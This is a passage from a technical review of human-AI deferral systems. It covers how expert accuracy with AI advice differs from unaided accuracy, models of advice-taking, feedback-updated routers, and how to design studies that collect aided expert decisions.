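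The model can also serve as the reference. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing*, describe a two-stage form of deferral in which the developer trains the model first and then adds it to the list of experts. The developer can then run the fixed model on every labelled record to see where it is wrong, without asking anyone for more answers.

Take the earlier example of 100 cases in which the unaided expert is right on 75 and the model on 60. With α at 0.4 and β at 0.6, the expert is right on 64 after seeing the model's prediction. The aided expert's error rate of 36% can be split in two ways:

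| Reference | Reference wrong, w | Aided error if reference is right, u0 | Aided error if reference is wrong, u1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same expert, unaided | 25% | 20% | 84% |
| The model | 40% | 10% | 75% |

Both rows give 36%, but nobody can directly observe the top row's figures because they require two independent answers from the same person. The bottom row needs only one aided answer per case, plus the model's prediction and the true label.

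In this example the model is also the more informative reference. If a tenth of the records include an aided answer, using the model would reduce the variance of the estimated error rate by about 40% compared with a plain average, and using the unaided expert would reduce it by about 30%. The model is a natural choice because when people see a model's prediction, their errors tend to depend on whether it is right. Montreuil and colleagues did not test this on human answers.

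### Entering the model's prediction as advice

The model can appear in the table as an expert, with its own row, answering without advice. It can also be a source of advice, with a column for showing its prediction to the human experts. The costs in that column reflect how accurate the experts are when they see the prediction. With one human expert, one display and no charge for the display, the lowest-cost pair matches the best option under the three-way rule that compares M, H0 − f and H1 − f.

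Each display regime needs its own column. The framework allows at most one source per case, so the combination of a deferral notice and a prediction has to count as a separate source. The penalty for each column can include the extra time people spend reading the display.

The system can compute the model's prediction before choosing a pair, so the router can use the prediction and its score as inputs even if it then hides them from the expert. With a paid source, such as the bank's device report, the router has to decide whether to buy the report before its contents are available.

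Each pairing of expert and display has its own error rate to estimate, so the number grows quickly. Five radiologists and four displays, counting no display as one, require 20 error rates, and the model alone adds one more. Treating the radiologists as one average expert reduces the total from 21 to five, but the router can then no longer send a case to the radiologist who makes the best use of the prediction.

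## Adjusting unaided estimates with models of advice-taking and with feedback

Learned display policies and routers that choose pairs of experts and advice need answers from experts who saw the advice. A team with few such records can instead use a model of how people take advice to predict aided accuracy from unaided accuracy. It can also launch the system with a rough estimate and correct it as outcomes arrive.

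### One probability of following advice

*Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) models a person making a series of decisions, as in driving or a game. At each step, a machine can recommend an action or give no advice. Without advice, the person acts as they usually would. When advised, they take the recommended action with probability θ, called the adherence level, and otherwise choose among the remaining actions in their usual proportions.

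This definition works poorly for yes-or-no questions, where a person who doesn't give the recommended answer must give the other one. If θ is the same on every case, predicted aided accuracy is θM + (1 − θ)(1 − M), which doesn't depend on the expert's own skill at all. *When not to help* (2025) uses a more suitable version, in which the person either follows the advice or decides alone. That paper assumes the advice is never wrong. If the advice is right with probability M, the prediction becomes

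H1 = θM + (1 − θ)H0.

In the earlier example, where the unaided expert is right on 75% of cases and the model on 60%, a θ of 0.4 gives an accuracy of 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 75% = 69%.

This is the earlier case of equal switching rates, so without a fee the correction never changes the router's decision. But if people follow right and wrong advice at different rates, their actual aided accuracy can fall on the opposite side of the model's accuracy from the corrected estimate.

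Suppose a developer runs a pilot with 100 disagreements between experts and the AI, and the AI is right in 80. If experts switch to the AI's answer in 40% of the disagreements where it is right and 80% of those where it is wrong, they switch 48 times, so the developer sets θ to 0.48. The first row of the table applies this rate to the earlier example in which b is 25 and c is 10. The second row does the same for the example in which b is 10 and c is 15, with different switching rates.

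| Switching when the AI is right / wrong | Single rate, θ | Unaided expert | Model | Predicted with advice | Actual with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% / 80% | 0.48 | 75 | 60 | 67.8 | 59 |
| 60% / 10% | 0.50 | 60 | 65 | 62.5 | 68 |

In the first row, the developer would defer cases that the model should answer, and in the second, the developer would not defer cases that an aided expert should answer.

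Measured rates usually differ by less than this, but the difference still matters. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people switched in about 29% of disagreements overall. A developer using that single rate would predict that advice raises accuracy by 2.3 points, about half the 4.5 points that the separate rates give.

Chen and colleagues let θ depend on the situation and on the advice, but this only partly solves the problem because θ still averages over cases the model can't distinguish. For example, a radiologist with the patients' charts might follow a correct prediction on one X-ray and reject a wrong one on another that the model can't tell apart from the first.

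Adherence also varies with the display. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found that display design affected how often people followed correct advice, but found no detectable change in how often they overrode wrong advice. A developer who sees adherence rise after a redesign therefore can't assume that people have become better at judging the advice.

### Whether people use advice, and how far they move

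A more detailed model separates the decision to use advice from the weight people give it. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, developed this "activation-integration" model from experiments with over 1,100 crowdworkers. Participants judged, for example, which period a painting came from or whether an online comment was sarcastic. They answered by moving a slider between two options, then saw advice marked on the same scale and could move the slider again.

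The model has two stages:

1. Activation: the person either uses the advice or ignores it. The researchers counted any move of at least 3.5% of the slider's length as using it.
2. Integration: a person who uses the advice moves some part of the way towards it. The usual measure is the weight of advice, (second answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

In the main experiments, participants used the advice in 34% to 54.5% of responses, depending on the task and on whether the researchers labelled it as coming from an AI or from people. The label affected how often people used the advice, but not how much they changed their responses when they did. An increase of one standard deviation in a person's confidence lowered the odds of using the advice by about 44%, and the same increase in the advice's confidence raised them by about 24%.

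The researchers also tested 37 dermatologists, who decided whether to biopsy skin lesions. The dermatologists used advice in about 30% of responses. Those with more years of practice used it less often, but experience had no detectable effect on how far they shifted their judgments when they did use it.

People can move the slider without changing their answer, so to predict switching, a developer needs to know how confident each expert was as well as the activation rate. Suppose the scale runs from −1 (certain and wrong) to +1 (certain and right), and the AI gives a wrong answer at −0.8. Half of experts use the advice and move 40% of the way towards it. An unsure expert who starts at 0.2 and uses the advice ends at −0.2 and is now wrong. A more confident expert who starts at 0.6 and uses it ends at 0.04 and is still right. The harmful switching rate is 0.5 for the unsure experts and zero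 for the confident ones, even though both groups use the advice equally often.

The model can therefore predict different rates for right and wrong advice if experts are more confident when they are right. But it needs archives that include confidence ratings as well as diagnoses. The eight-point ratings in the chest X-ray study by Farzaneh and colleagues would be suitable.

### How well these models predict new answers

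Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested the two-stage model on people whose data had not been used to fit it. They trained a small neural network for each stage on data from four tasks, with about 7,900 responses in total. The first network predicted whether new participants would use the advice, scoring above 0.81 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The second explained 73% of the variation in how much people changed their answers, among test responses where they used the advice.

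All participants in a task answered the same 32 questions, so the test covered new people but not new cases. A router has to predict answers to new cases too. The researchers used the networks to work out how to exaggerate the AI's confidence so that people would make better decisions, but they caution that their method is not yet suitable for practical use.

More recently, Berger and colleagues used a simpler formula to predict whether people would do better with AI advice or with a second person breaking ties. Its predictions were correct in 37 of 41 comparisons, and the differences in the other four were small or uncertain. However, they estimated the switching rates from the same datasets, so the result supports the formula but doesn't show that rates from one task apply to another.

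*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) replaces the two rates with the overlap between the person's evidence and the AI's, the person's awareness of that overlap, and their trust in the AI. It uses these to derive when a person with advice does better than the person or the AI alone. In a simulation, adjusting people's trust in the AI recovered about 2.6 points of accuracy with a strong AI and almost nothing with a weak one. To use this model on unaided records, a developer would still have to find out how aware the experts are of the overlap and how much they trust the AI.

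None of these papers tested predictions of aided accuracy on cases selected by a deferral policy. Until someone does, a developer can use a behavioural model to calculate a range for aided accuracy instead of a single estimate. In the four sets of measurements compared earlier, α ran from 0.15 to 0.48 and β from 0.17 to 0.34. In the example with b = 25 and c = 10, the aided expert is right on 68 cases even with the worst combination of these rates. That is above the AI model's 60, so deferring is right throughout the range. If b were only 12, the unaided expert would be right on 62 cases and the aided expert on anywhere from 59 to 65, so a developer couldn't tell from unaided records whether deferring was right.

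### Updating the router from the expert's record

Once the system is running, outcomes on deferred cases show how accurate experts are with the display actually in use. Mou and colleagues' router uses such outcomes to track an expert's accuracy as it changes. This tracked accuracy replaces H0(x) in the standard rule.

To track that accuracy, the router uses a recurrent network, a neural network that carries forward a summary of earlier cases. For each new case, the network receives the case's features and whether the expert was right on the most recent deferred case with a known outcome, even if the model has answered other cases since.

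The router outperformed standard learning to defer on all three tasks. On CIFAR-10 photographs, it raised system accuracy by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points, depending on the expert. On hate speech, the gains were 0.9 to 1.4 points. On chest X-rays from a general group of patients, it raised the average score from 0.792 to 0.836, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

These tests used simulated experts. For the photographs, their accuracy followed that of three real annotators over a labelling session. For the X-rays, it followed a published pattern of fatigue over a working week, which the researchers exaggerated to make the methods easier to distinguish. The researchers also replayed the three annotators' actual answers and found similar gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the smallest could be due to chance.

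Most of the improvement came from learning when accuracy usually changes. Withholding all feedback about the photograph annotators' answers lowered system accuracy by at most 0.36 points. Feedback was more useful when an expert's accuracy changed in a way not seen in the training data. When one annotator's accuracy temporarily dropped by 15 points, feedback raised system accuracy by 0.58 points.

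Showing experts predictions for the first time would also introduce a change that is absent from unaided training data. But the drift in these experiments came from causes such as fatigue and practice, and Mou and colleagues acknowledge that their router may not fully capture biases such as anchoring. A tired expert and one who copies the model's errors can have the same record of right and wrong answers, but more of the second expert's errors fall on cases the model gets wrong. A developer could help the router tell them apart by also giving it whether the model was right on each deferred case, which can be checked against the same true label.

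### Learning which support suits which person

A system can also learn from outcomes which form of support works best for each person. Modiste, a tool from Bhatt and colleagues, starts with an assumed 50% error rate under every form of support and updates these estimates from outcomes, so it needs no earlier records of the person working with advice.

In simulations based on real participants' answers, Bhatt and colleagues measured how much Modiste helped people who needed different support on different kinds of case. On the image task, after about 90 answers, these people's error rate with the better version of Modiste was 8 points above the lowest they could achieve. The gap was 15 points when everyone followed the majority's policy and 27 points with the best single form of support. People who did equally well with every form of support gained nothing from Modiste.

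On exam questions, Modiste did no better on average than always showing the language model's answers. But it often learned to withhold the answers on mathematics, the model's weakest subject, from people who were good at mathematics.

Modiste gets an outcome for the person on every case because a person always answers, but a deferral router gets no expert outcome on the cases it leaves to the model, because the expert never sees them.

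### The blind spot in deployment feedback

If a router wrongly defers a kind of case, the expert's errors accumulate and the router's estimate of expert accuracy falls. But if it wrongly stops deferring those cases, it gets no more expert answers that could correct the estimate. Mou and colleagues note that a system that rarely defers cannot detect when a tired expert has recovered.

A short run of bad luck can cause this. Suppose an aided expert is right on 70% of one kind of case and the model on 60%. A router that checks the expert's first ten answers and stops deferring if five or fewer are right has a 15% chance of stopping. If it stops, its accuracy on later cases of that kind is 10 points lower than if it had kept deferring.

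The unaided estimate can also create the blind spot at launch. In the second row of the earlier table, a router fitted on unaided records keeps every case, so there are never any aided answers to show that an expert who saw the prediction would do better.

Sometimes the true labels are missing too. In the setting of *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), the system receives the true label for a query only if it defers the query, and only after an expert has worked through the queue to reach and handle it. It therefore gets no evidence about the model's errors on the queries it doesn't defer.

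One remedy is to defer a small random share of the cases that the router would otherwise keep. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) studies routers that receive feedback only on the option they choose. In this setting, its method needs an exploration rate above zero, so that options that currently look worse can still be chosen.

If the router randomly defers a share ε of the cases it would keep, the average cost per kept case is

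ε × (M − H1 + f).

Suppose the model is right on 90% of these cases and the aided expert on 80%. Randomly deferring 200 of 10,000 cases (2%) to experts would cause about 20 extra errors, in addition to the experts' fees.

Small advantages take a long time to detect. In the example where the aided expert is right on 68% of cases and the model on 65%, it takes about 660 randomly deferred cases for the 3-point difference to reach twice its standard error. If the system randomly defers 2% of cases, it would have to process about 33,000 cases of that kind. These figures assume that the expert and the model are scored on the same cases; scoring them on separate cases would take about 2,000 cases for each. A 10-point advantage would usually be detectable in fewer than 100 randomly deferred cases.

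A developer can limit random deferral to the kinds of case where the estimated accuracies are close or the expert's record is old. It also makes sense to exclude cases where an expert's error could do serious harm, although the router will then get no data on them. Random deferral measures accuracy only under the current display, so comparing displays would also require randomising what experts see.

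### When experts learn how far to trust the AI

Experts' accuracy with AI advice, even when measured well, can change as they gain experience with the AI. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged whether an AI was right about which colour of moving dots was more common. The colours were equally common, so participants could rely only on the AI's stated confidence and on feedback after each of 50 trials. The AI was right half the time.

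| AI's stated confidence | Accuracy, first 10 trials | Accuracy, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Most people learned to correct for confidence that was too high or too low. When confidence was reversed, 44% of people were still accurate on 60% or fewer of the last 20 trials, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups.

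In the standard condition, people went from accepting 72% of correct AI answers to accepting 90%, and from accepting 48% of wrong ones to accepting 18%. If experts' switching rates changed in the same way in the example with b = 25 and c = 10, displaying predictions would at first lower their accuracy from 75% to about 70%, but by the end would raise it to almost 80%. Real changes would probably be smaller, because the participants had no answers of their own to give up and an ideal observer could have used the AI's confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones 97% of the time.

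Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model that could predict how aided accuracy will change:

log-odds of perceived AI accuracy = trust + sensitivity × log-odds of stated confidence.

After each trial, both trust and sensitivity change in proportion to the gap between the outcome and what the person expected. For example, participants initially treated an AI that reported 50% confidence as about 65% accurate. At the average learning rate in the group with the overconfident AI, one wrong answer at that confidence would lower that estimate to about 58%. The model matched 75% of participants' judgments.

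This kind of learning depends on feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the model persuaded them 67% of the time if it had been consistently right and 21% if it had been consistently wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the model's past accuracy made no reliable difference. Developers should therefore expect experts' aided accuracy to change if they share outcomes with them, and experts who don't see outcomes may keep following bad advice.

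People may also adjust their trust in occasional steps. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people received feedback on an AI and then rated how likely it was to be right in future. The rating didn't change in 67.3% of trials, though some people may have changed their minds too slightly to move it.

*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) derives a limit on how quickly anyone could learn to use an AI's confidence. The limit is expressed as regret, the total extra loss compared with always using the best rule. If people distinguish m levels of their own confidence and the AI displays n levels, worst-case regret after T decisions is at least proportional to √(m × n × T), so learning can be slower when there are more levels.

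Learning is easier if the AI's confidence and the person's are aligned, meaning that a "yes" never becomes less likely when both are more confident in it. The person then needs only one cut-off on the AI's confidence for each level of their own, and an algorithm that uses this has regret of order √(m × T × log T), regardless of n. Both results assume that the person always finds out the right answer. They describe what is possible rather than how fast people actually learn.

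Anyone building a router that tracks experts while they are learning has to decide how many past cases it should use. If an expert is right about 70% of the time, their last 100 deferred cases give an estimate with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. Using the last 400 would halve the error but mix answers from different stages of learning. In the experiment by Li and Steyvers, accuracy rose by more than 20 points within 50 trials, which is too fast for either estimate to track.

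## What data must be collected, and how

Tracking experts' accuracy after launch is slow, and a router gets no expert answers on the cases it never defers. Before launch, developers therefore need a reasonable estimate of how accurate experts are with AI advice. The accuracy they can estimate depends on what the experts could see when they answered.

### What each kind of record can identify

Unaided answers, true labels and the model's predictions are enough to calculate H0, M and the four shares a to d, but not the switching rates. Unaided skill is also a poor guide to how experts respond to advice. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) compared 140 radiologists' readings of chest X-rays with and without AI. A radiologist's unaided error did not reliably predict how much the AI would help them, and neither did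 years of experience, specialising in chest imaging or having used AI tools before.

Aided answers alone give H1 under the display the experts saw. If the display is fixed, the corrected rule needs nothing more, since it compares H1 only with M. But aided answers don't show which answers experts would have reached on their own and which they took from the AI. Suppose aided experts are right on 60% of the cases the model gets wrong. They might have ignored the AI and been right on 60% anyway, in which case hiding the prediction would gain nothing on these cases. Or they might have been right on 80% unaided and abandoned a quarter of those answers after seeing the prediction, in which case hiding it would gain up to 20 points.

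A developer can estimate both H0 and H1 by collecting aided answers from some experts and unaided answers from others. Splitting the cases by whether the model was right also gives net switching rates, like those calculated for the camera-trap experiment.

Collecting each person's answer before and after they see the AI's advice shows directly when they switch. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses these paired answers to calculate a "switch fraction", the share of cases in which people changed their first answer to match the AI's. It separately reports an "agreement fraction", the share of final answers that match the AI's, which requires only the aided answers.

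The table gives the minimum data for each correction. Every row also requires true labels and the model's predictions.

| Correction | Minimum data from experts |
|---|---|
| Standard rule, nothing on display | Unaided answers |
| Corrected rule for a fixed display | Answers given with that display |
| Thresholds on a displayed score | Answers given with the score, across its whole range |
| Unaided accuracy adjusted by switching rates | Unaided answers, plus a pilot with first and revised answers |
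| Choosing when to display advice, with or without automation | Answers with and without advice, from comparable experts on the same kinds of case |
| Choosing among pairs of expert and display | Answers for each pair on a random share of cases, plus a reference answer on every case |
| Updating the router in use | Outcomes on deferred cases, plus some random deferrals |
| Choosing support for each person | Repeated outcomes for that person under each form of support |

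The rows that combine answers from different experts also depend on the identification assumptions described earlier, such as unconfoundedness and overlap.

### Separate groups or the same experts twice

The simplest way to collect answers both with and without AI advice is to assign each expert at random to one display. Experts in the group without advice never see any during the study, so it can't influence their answers. But differences in skill between experts add noise to the comparison. Agarwal and colleagues judged this design impractical for radiologists, who are expensive to hire, unless the expected effect was very large.

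The August 2026 version of their radiology experiment, with 227 participants, combines three other designs:

- 159 radiologists each read 60 patients' X-rays, half with AI and half without, and never saw the same patient twice.
- 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients' X-rays with and without AI, in sessions at least two weeks apart.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients' X-rays without AI and then the same 50 with it.

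In all three designs, each radiologist's general skill cancels out of the comparison. Reading different patients under each display also prevents memory of a case from influencing the answer, but can't show how a radiologist's answer to the same case changes. Repeating the cases shows this if the washout period (the gap between readings) is long enough and the order is balanced. Agarwal and colleagues checked the washout in their own data and found that radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's prediction when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session. The third design needs no washout, but can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of reading the case a second time.

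Many diagnostic studies have experts work both with and without AI. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* counted 67 that compared clinicians alone with clinicians using AI, and 42 of them used multi-reader or within-subject designs. The order of the two conditions is not always balanced. In *Validation of a Deep Learning Model for Detecting Chest Pathologies*, three readers assessed every X-ray alone and then again with AI a month later. A month reduces memory of the images, but any effect of practice would still look like an effect of the AI. Unaided work also came first in the clinician study by Jabbour and colleagues and in *The virtual reference radiologist*. In the latter, the gap between sessions averaged only 6.3 days and was sometimes zero.

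A hospital can also collect records with and without AI during routine work. *Artificial intelligence for pediatric fracture detection* describes an emergency department that switched its AI on and off on alternating days. Doctors changed the diagnosis the next day in 5.7% of the 262 examinations with AI and 8.6% of the 405 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Technical failures moved some examinations into the group without AI. If failures are more common on busy days, they bias the comparison.

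### Ordinary inconsistency can look like switching

People sometimes answer the same case differently on two occasions, even without advice. If an expert is equally likely to get certain cases right or wrong on any reading, half of the wrong first answers will be right the second time. If the developer displayed the AI's correct prediction at the second reading, they would measure a helpful switching rate of 0.5 even for an expert who ignored the AI completely.

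When Yu and colleagues used the same cases to measure both radiologists' unaided error and the benefit of AI, each extra point of unaided error appeared to add about 0.36 points of benefit. The association was no longer significant when they measured the two on separate cases. Using the same cases had inflated the estimate, because radiologists who had done badly on a case partly by chance tended to do better on it the next time, with or without help.

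With a balanced order, this inconsistency does not bias the average difference between H1 and H0, and most of the corrections need only that difference. But it biases switching rates calculated from repeated readings. A developer who wants those rates should include a group that reads the cases twice without AI, and subtract the rate at which that group changes its answers.

### Whether answering first changes how people use advice

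Asking for an answer immediately before showing the advice avoids most of this inconsistency, but committing to an answer can make people less willing to change it. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a paper on pathologists, uses the term "commitment bias" for sticking to a first assessment regardless of the AI's output.

In the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, the eight veterinary radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice revised only 70 of 10,560 findings, equivalent to about 5% of the findings on which they had disagreed with the AI. In the studies compared earlier, people adopted correct advice 15% to 48% of the time.

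The other 11 radiologists saw the AI's output together with the image. When the AI flagged a finding, they marked it as present 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered first. On findings that radiologists usually agree about, they were right 96% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 94% for those who answered first, and 62% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 66%. These differences in accuracy are small relative to their standard errors, but they suggest that switching rates from an answer-first study would understate both the benefit and the harm of displaying advice from the start.

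The effect of order varies between studies. Fogliato and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with members of the public that found no difference between the two workflows. *First Impressions* (2026) tested AI summaries of product reviews and found that the summaries influenced readers more when they came before the customers' reviews. Order had much less effect on how much the customers' reviews influenced readers.

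*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer trial in which doctors revised their answers considerably. Seventy clinicians diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis and 82% after it, while those who saw the analysis first scored 85%. The 3-point difference was not significant, but the trial was designed to detect only a 10-point difference. Clinicians who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (95% confidence interval, 1.1 to 16).

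If the AI can read the clinician's answer, collecting that answer first can change the AI's advice as well as the clinician's response to it. In a sample of 58 cases from the trial, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the clinician had answered first, and in 3% when the AI had answered first. Everett and colleagues interpret this as the AI anchoring on the clinician's input. A developer can prevent this by saving the AI's answer before giving it the clinician's.

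Answer-first data suit a system that will require experts to answer before seeing the AI's advice. For other systems, the developer can measure the effect of committing to an answer first by randomising whether experts answer before or after the advice appears. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) included a condition in which each question was randomly assigned no AI, AI from the start, or AI after a first answer.

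### How many decisions a study needs

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a display changes expert accuracy by 5 points from around 70%. A common rule of thumb for the number of independent decisions in each group is

n = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is accuracy and d is the difference to detect. The factor of 16 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Here n is 16 × 0.21 / 0.0025, or about 1,340 decisions with the display and 1,340 without it.

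Decisions by the same expert are not independent, because some experts are better than others. If each expert makes m decisions and the correlation between them is ρ, the developer has to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 50 decisions per expert and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 3.45, so each group needs about 4,640 decisions from 93 experts. Asking each expert for more decisions soon stops helping, because each group would need 67 experts even if each made unlimited decisions.

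Having each expert work under both displays reduces this number because differences in general skill cancel out. Experts still differ in how they respond to advice, so decisions by the same expert remain correlated, as do decisions about the same case. Agarwal and colleagues allow for both kinds of correlation in their standard errors.

The developer then multiplies this count by the number of groups of cases the router must distinguish. Eight groups would need about 21,500 decisions across both displays, before adjusting for correlation.

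Published studies vary widely in size. One of the smaller ones, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found that physicians gave a correct diagnosis in 65% of consultations without AI and 75% with it. The table compares it with studies described earlier. Its figures for Bondi, Jabbour and Agarwal and their colleagues are calculated from the study designs.

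| Study | Decisions without advice | Decisions with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists | 20,960 | 20,960 |
| Bondi and colleagues, no messages and prediction only | 3,960 | 3,960 |
| Jabbour and colleagues, predictions chosen for withholding | about 480 | about 470 |
| *Artificial intelligence for pediatric fracture detection* | 405 | 262 |
| *The virtual reference radiologist* | 240 | 240 |
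| *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot* | 120 | 140 |

Only the radiology experiment comes close to the size needed for eight groups. The camera-trap experiment had enough decisions for two groups, but all the decisions were about the same 80 images. In *The virtual reference radiologist*, accuracy rose from 75.4% to 78.3%, which was not statistically significant. By the rule of thumb, detecting a change that small would take more than 3,000 decisions in each group.

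A statistically significant gain from AI can still be too imprecise to show whether a case should go to the physician or the model. In the primary care study, the adjusted gain was 12.3 points (confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). If unaided physicians were 10 points less accurate than the model, the accuracy of aided physicians could be anywhere from about 7 points below the model's to 13 points above it.

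Developers can collect much less data by measuring only what the routing rule needs. If the display is fixed and the model's accuracy (M) is already known from a large labelled archive, they only need to test whether aided expert accuracy (H1) is higher than M. Detecting a 5-point gap then takes about 670 aided decisions and no unaided ones, a quarter of the total needed to compare two displays. A developer who might hide the prediction still needs both aided and unaided decisions.

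### Which cases to sample

The number of aided decisions needed also depends on how far aided accuracy is from model accuracy. If experts are around 70% accurate and the model's accuracy is known, confirming a 20-point gap takes about 40 aided decisions. A 10-point gap takes about 170, a 3-point gap nearly 1,900, and a 1-point gap about 16,800.

Most of the budget should therefore go to cases near the decision boundary, where H1 and M are close and an estimation error could change the routing. But the very closest cases are hardly worth resolving, because misrouting them lowers accuracy by only a point or so.

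The boundary depends on H1, which the developer doesn't yet know. The developer can start by combining unaided records with a plausible range of switching rates to predict a range for H1 in each group of cases, then sampling the groups whose range includes M. A group that makes up 20% of the workload should also get more of the budget than an equally uncertain group that makes up 1%.

The sample must also include cases that the current policy does not defer, since the policy may be wrong about them. Even if the true outcome becomes known on every case, as it can in the setting of *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, the expert's answer is available only if the system queries the expert. Randomly deferring some of these cases during deployment can supply the missing answers, as can a separate study that includes both cases the policy would defer and cases it would not.

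Sampling difficult cases more heavily changes the mix of cases, which can change how experts answer. Fogliato and colleagues chose the images on which radiologists disagreed most, to make anchoring easier to detect, so their results may not describe ordinary practice. In their user studies, Giacchetta and colleagues instead gave each participant a set of cases that resembled the full test set, including its share of fraudulent emails.

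As a compromise, the developer can give each expert a realistic mix of deferred cases plus some extra cases from near the boundary, then weight the answers to correct for the extra cases when calculating overall accuracy. If one kind of case appears three times as often as it would in use, each answer to it gets a weight of one third.

### Matching the display and keeping labels independent

The study must use the display that experts will see in practice, including details that may seem minor. In the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, a red triangle appeared next to any finding for which the AI's confidence was at least 60%. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start marked 48% of findings as present when the confidence was just above that threshold, and 20% when it was just below. The AI's confidence was nearly the same in both groups, and much of the jump came from the triangle.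 Moving the threshold to 50% would change aided accuracy even with the same model and experts.

The timing of the advice also affects measured accuracy. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested decision support for emergencies, with a countdown and recommendations that appeared partway through each case. In 31 of 102 decisions assigned an incorrect recommendation, participants had answered and moved on before it appeared. These count as aided decisions in the study's design, but the advice could not have affected them. If the recommendation were ready when the case opened, more people would see it before answering, and the accuracy measured with delayed recommendations would no longer apply.

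The true labels must not come from the aided decisions. If the expert's final answer becomes the label, the expert is always right by definition. A second reviewer who saw the same prediction doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the model is wrong on 40 of 100 cases and the reviewer accepts 10 of those errors. The model then appears to be right on 70 cases instead of 60. An expert who adopted the same 10 errors is marked correct on those cases, so the harm from following wrong advice goes unmeasured there.

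Agarwal and colleagues avoided this by taking labels from five chest radiologists at another hospital, who saw the image and the clinical history but not the AI's predictions. They averaged the five probabilities and counted an abnormality as present if the average was above 50%. Other ways of turning expert opinions into a yes-or-no label agreed with theirs in at least 88.9% of cases. *Validation of a Deep Learning Model* also kept the radiologists who had set its labels out of its group of readers.

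Follow-up tests such as biopsies give more objective results, but the aided decision can affect who gets tested. If doctors order a biopsy only when they suspect cancer, cancers they dismiss because of the AI's advice may never enter the data. The developer can reduce this bias by arranging independent review of a random share of the cases that experts cleared.

### When measurements expire

A new model changes b and c, which the developer can recalculate from the archive. The developer also needs to check the switching rates again, because people may respond differently to the new model's mistakes. A new interface does not change b and c but can change both switching rates.

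Changing the deferral rate changes the mix of cases that experts receive and how often they see advice. The frequency of advice affected acceptance in the experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues. A developer who lowers a threshold so that the system defers 30% of cases instead of 10% should treat the old estimate of H1 as provisional.

Aided accuracy can also change while the system stays the same. In the 40-image veterinary experiment, radiologists who saw the AI first rated its advice as useful more often than those who answered first. The gap grew from under 10 percentage points on the first five images to about 30 on the last five, so attitudes shifted during the study. Over a longer period, experts may stop using the advice altogether. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a field study in which radiologists in two of three hospital departments ignored the AI's output because weighing it took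 too much effort. An estimate of their aided accuracy from the first week would have been out of date once they stopped using the advice.

True labels remain valid through all of these changes. Unaided answers stay valid longer than aided ones, but they too become outdated if the staff change or if long use of the AI affects how well people work alone. A small ongoing sample of aided decisions can show when to remeasure. About 170 decisions are usually enough to detect a 10-point change from a well-established accuracy of around 70%, but not a 3-point change.

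### When expert answers are scarce

Several methods train a router from only a few expert answers. Hemmer, Thede and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions*, do this in three steps:

1. Train a network on the true labels, so that it learns features that distinguish the cases.
2. Use those features and the few available expert answers to train a second model that predicts where the expert is right.
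3. Use the second model to generate artificial expert answers for the remaining cases, then train the router on the full set.

In tests of the method with simulated experts and real radiologists' readings, a small number of answers per class was enough for the combined system to outperform both the model and the expert alone. *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (2025) instead treats the missing answers as unknown quantities and estimates them while training the router.

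These methods do not turn unaided answers into aided ones, because artificial answers imitate the real ones used to generate them.

The same approach could work with a few aided answers, but the second model should also receive the displayed prediction and its score. Aided errors tend to fall on cases where the displayed prediction is wrong, and features that a network learned from the true labels may not separate those cases from the ones the model gets right. Each display would need its own set of real answers, and those answers would be out of date once the model or interface changed.

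A small aided sample may also contain few of the cases that matter most, which are those the model gets wrong. If the model is right on 90% of the cases in a sample of 100, only ten answers can help estimate the harmful switching rate. A developer with a labelled archive knows which cases the model got wrong and can include more of them, then correct the proportions by weighting. Including too many, however, would teach participants to distrust the AI.

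Evaluating the router takes just as many real decisions when the developer adds artificial answers. Ten thousand answers generated from 100 real ones still reflect only 100 human decisions, so counting them as independent makes the confidence interval too narrow. The same is true of altered copies of cases. Giacchetta and colleagues flipped, rotated and shifted their training images and kept the original human answers. This can help a network recognise the images, but it adds no information about how people respond to advice. The developer should therefore test the finished router on real aided answers from experts and cases not used in training.
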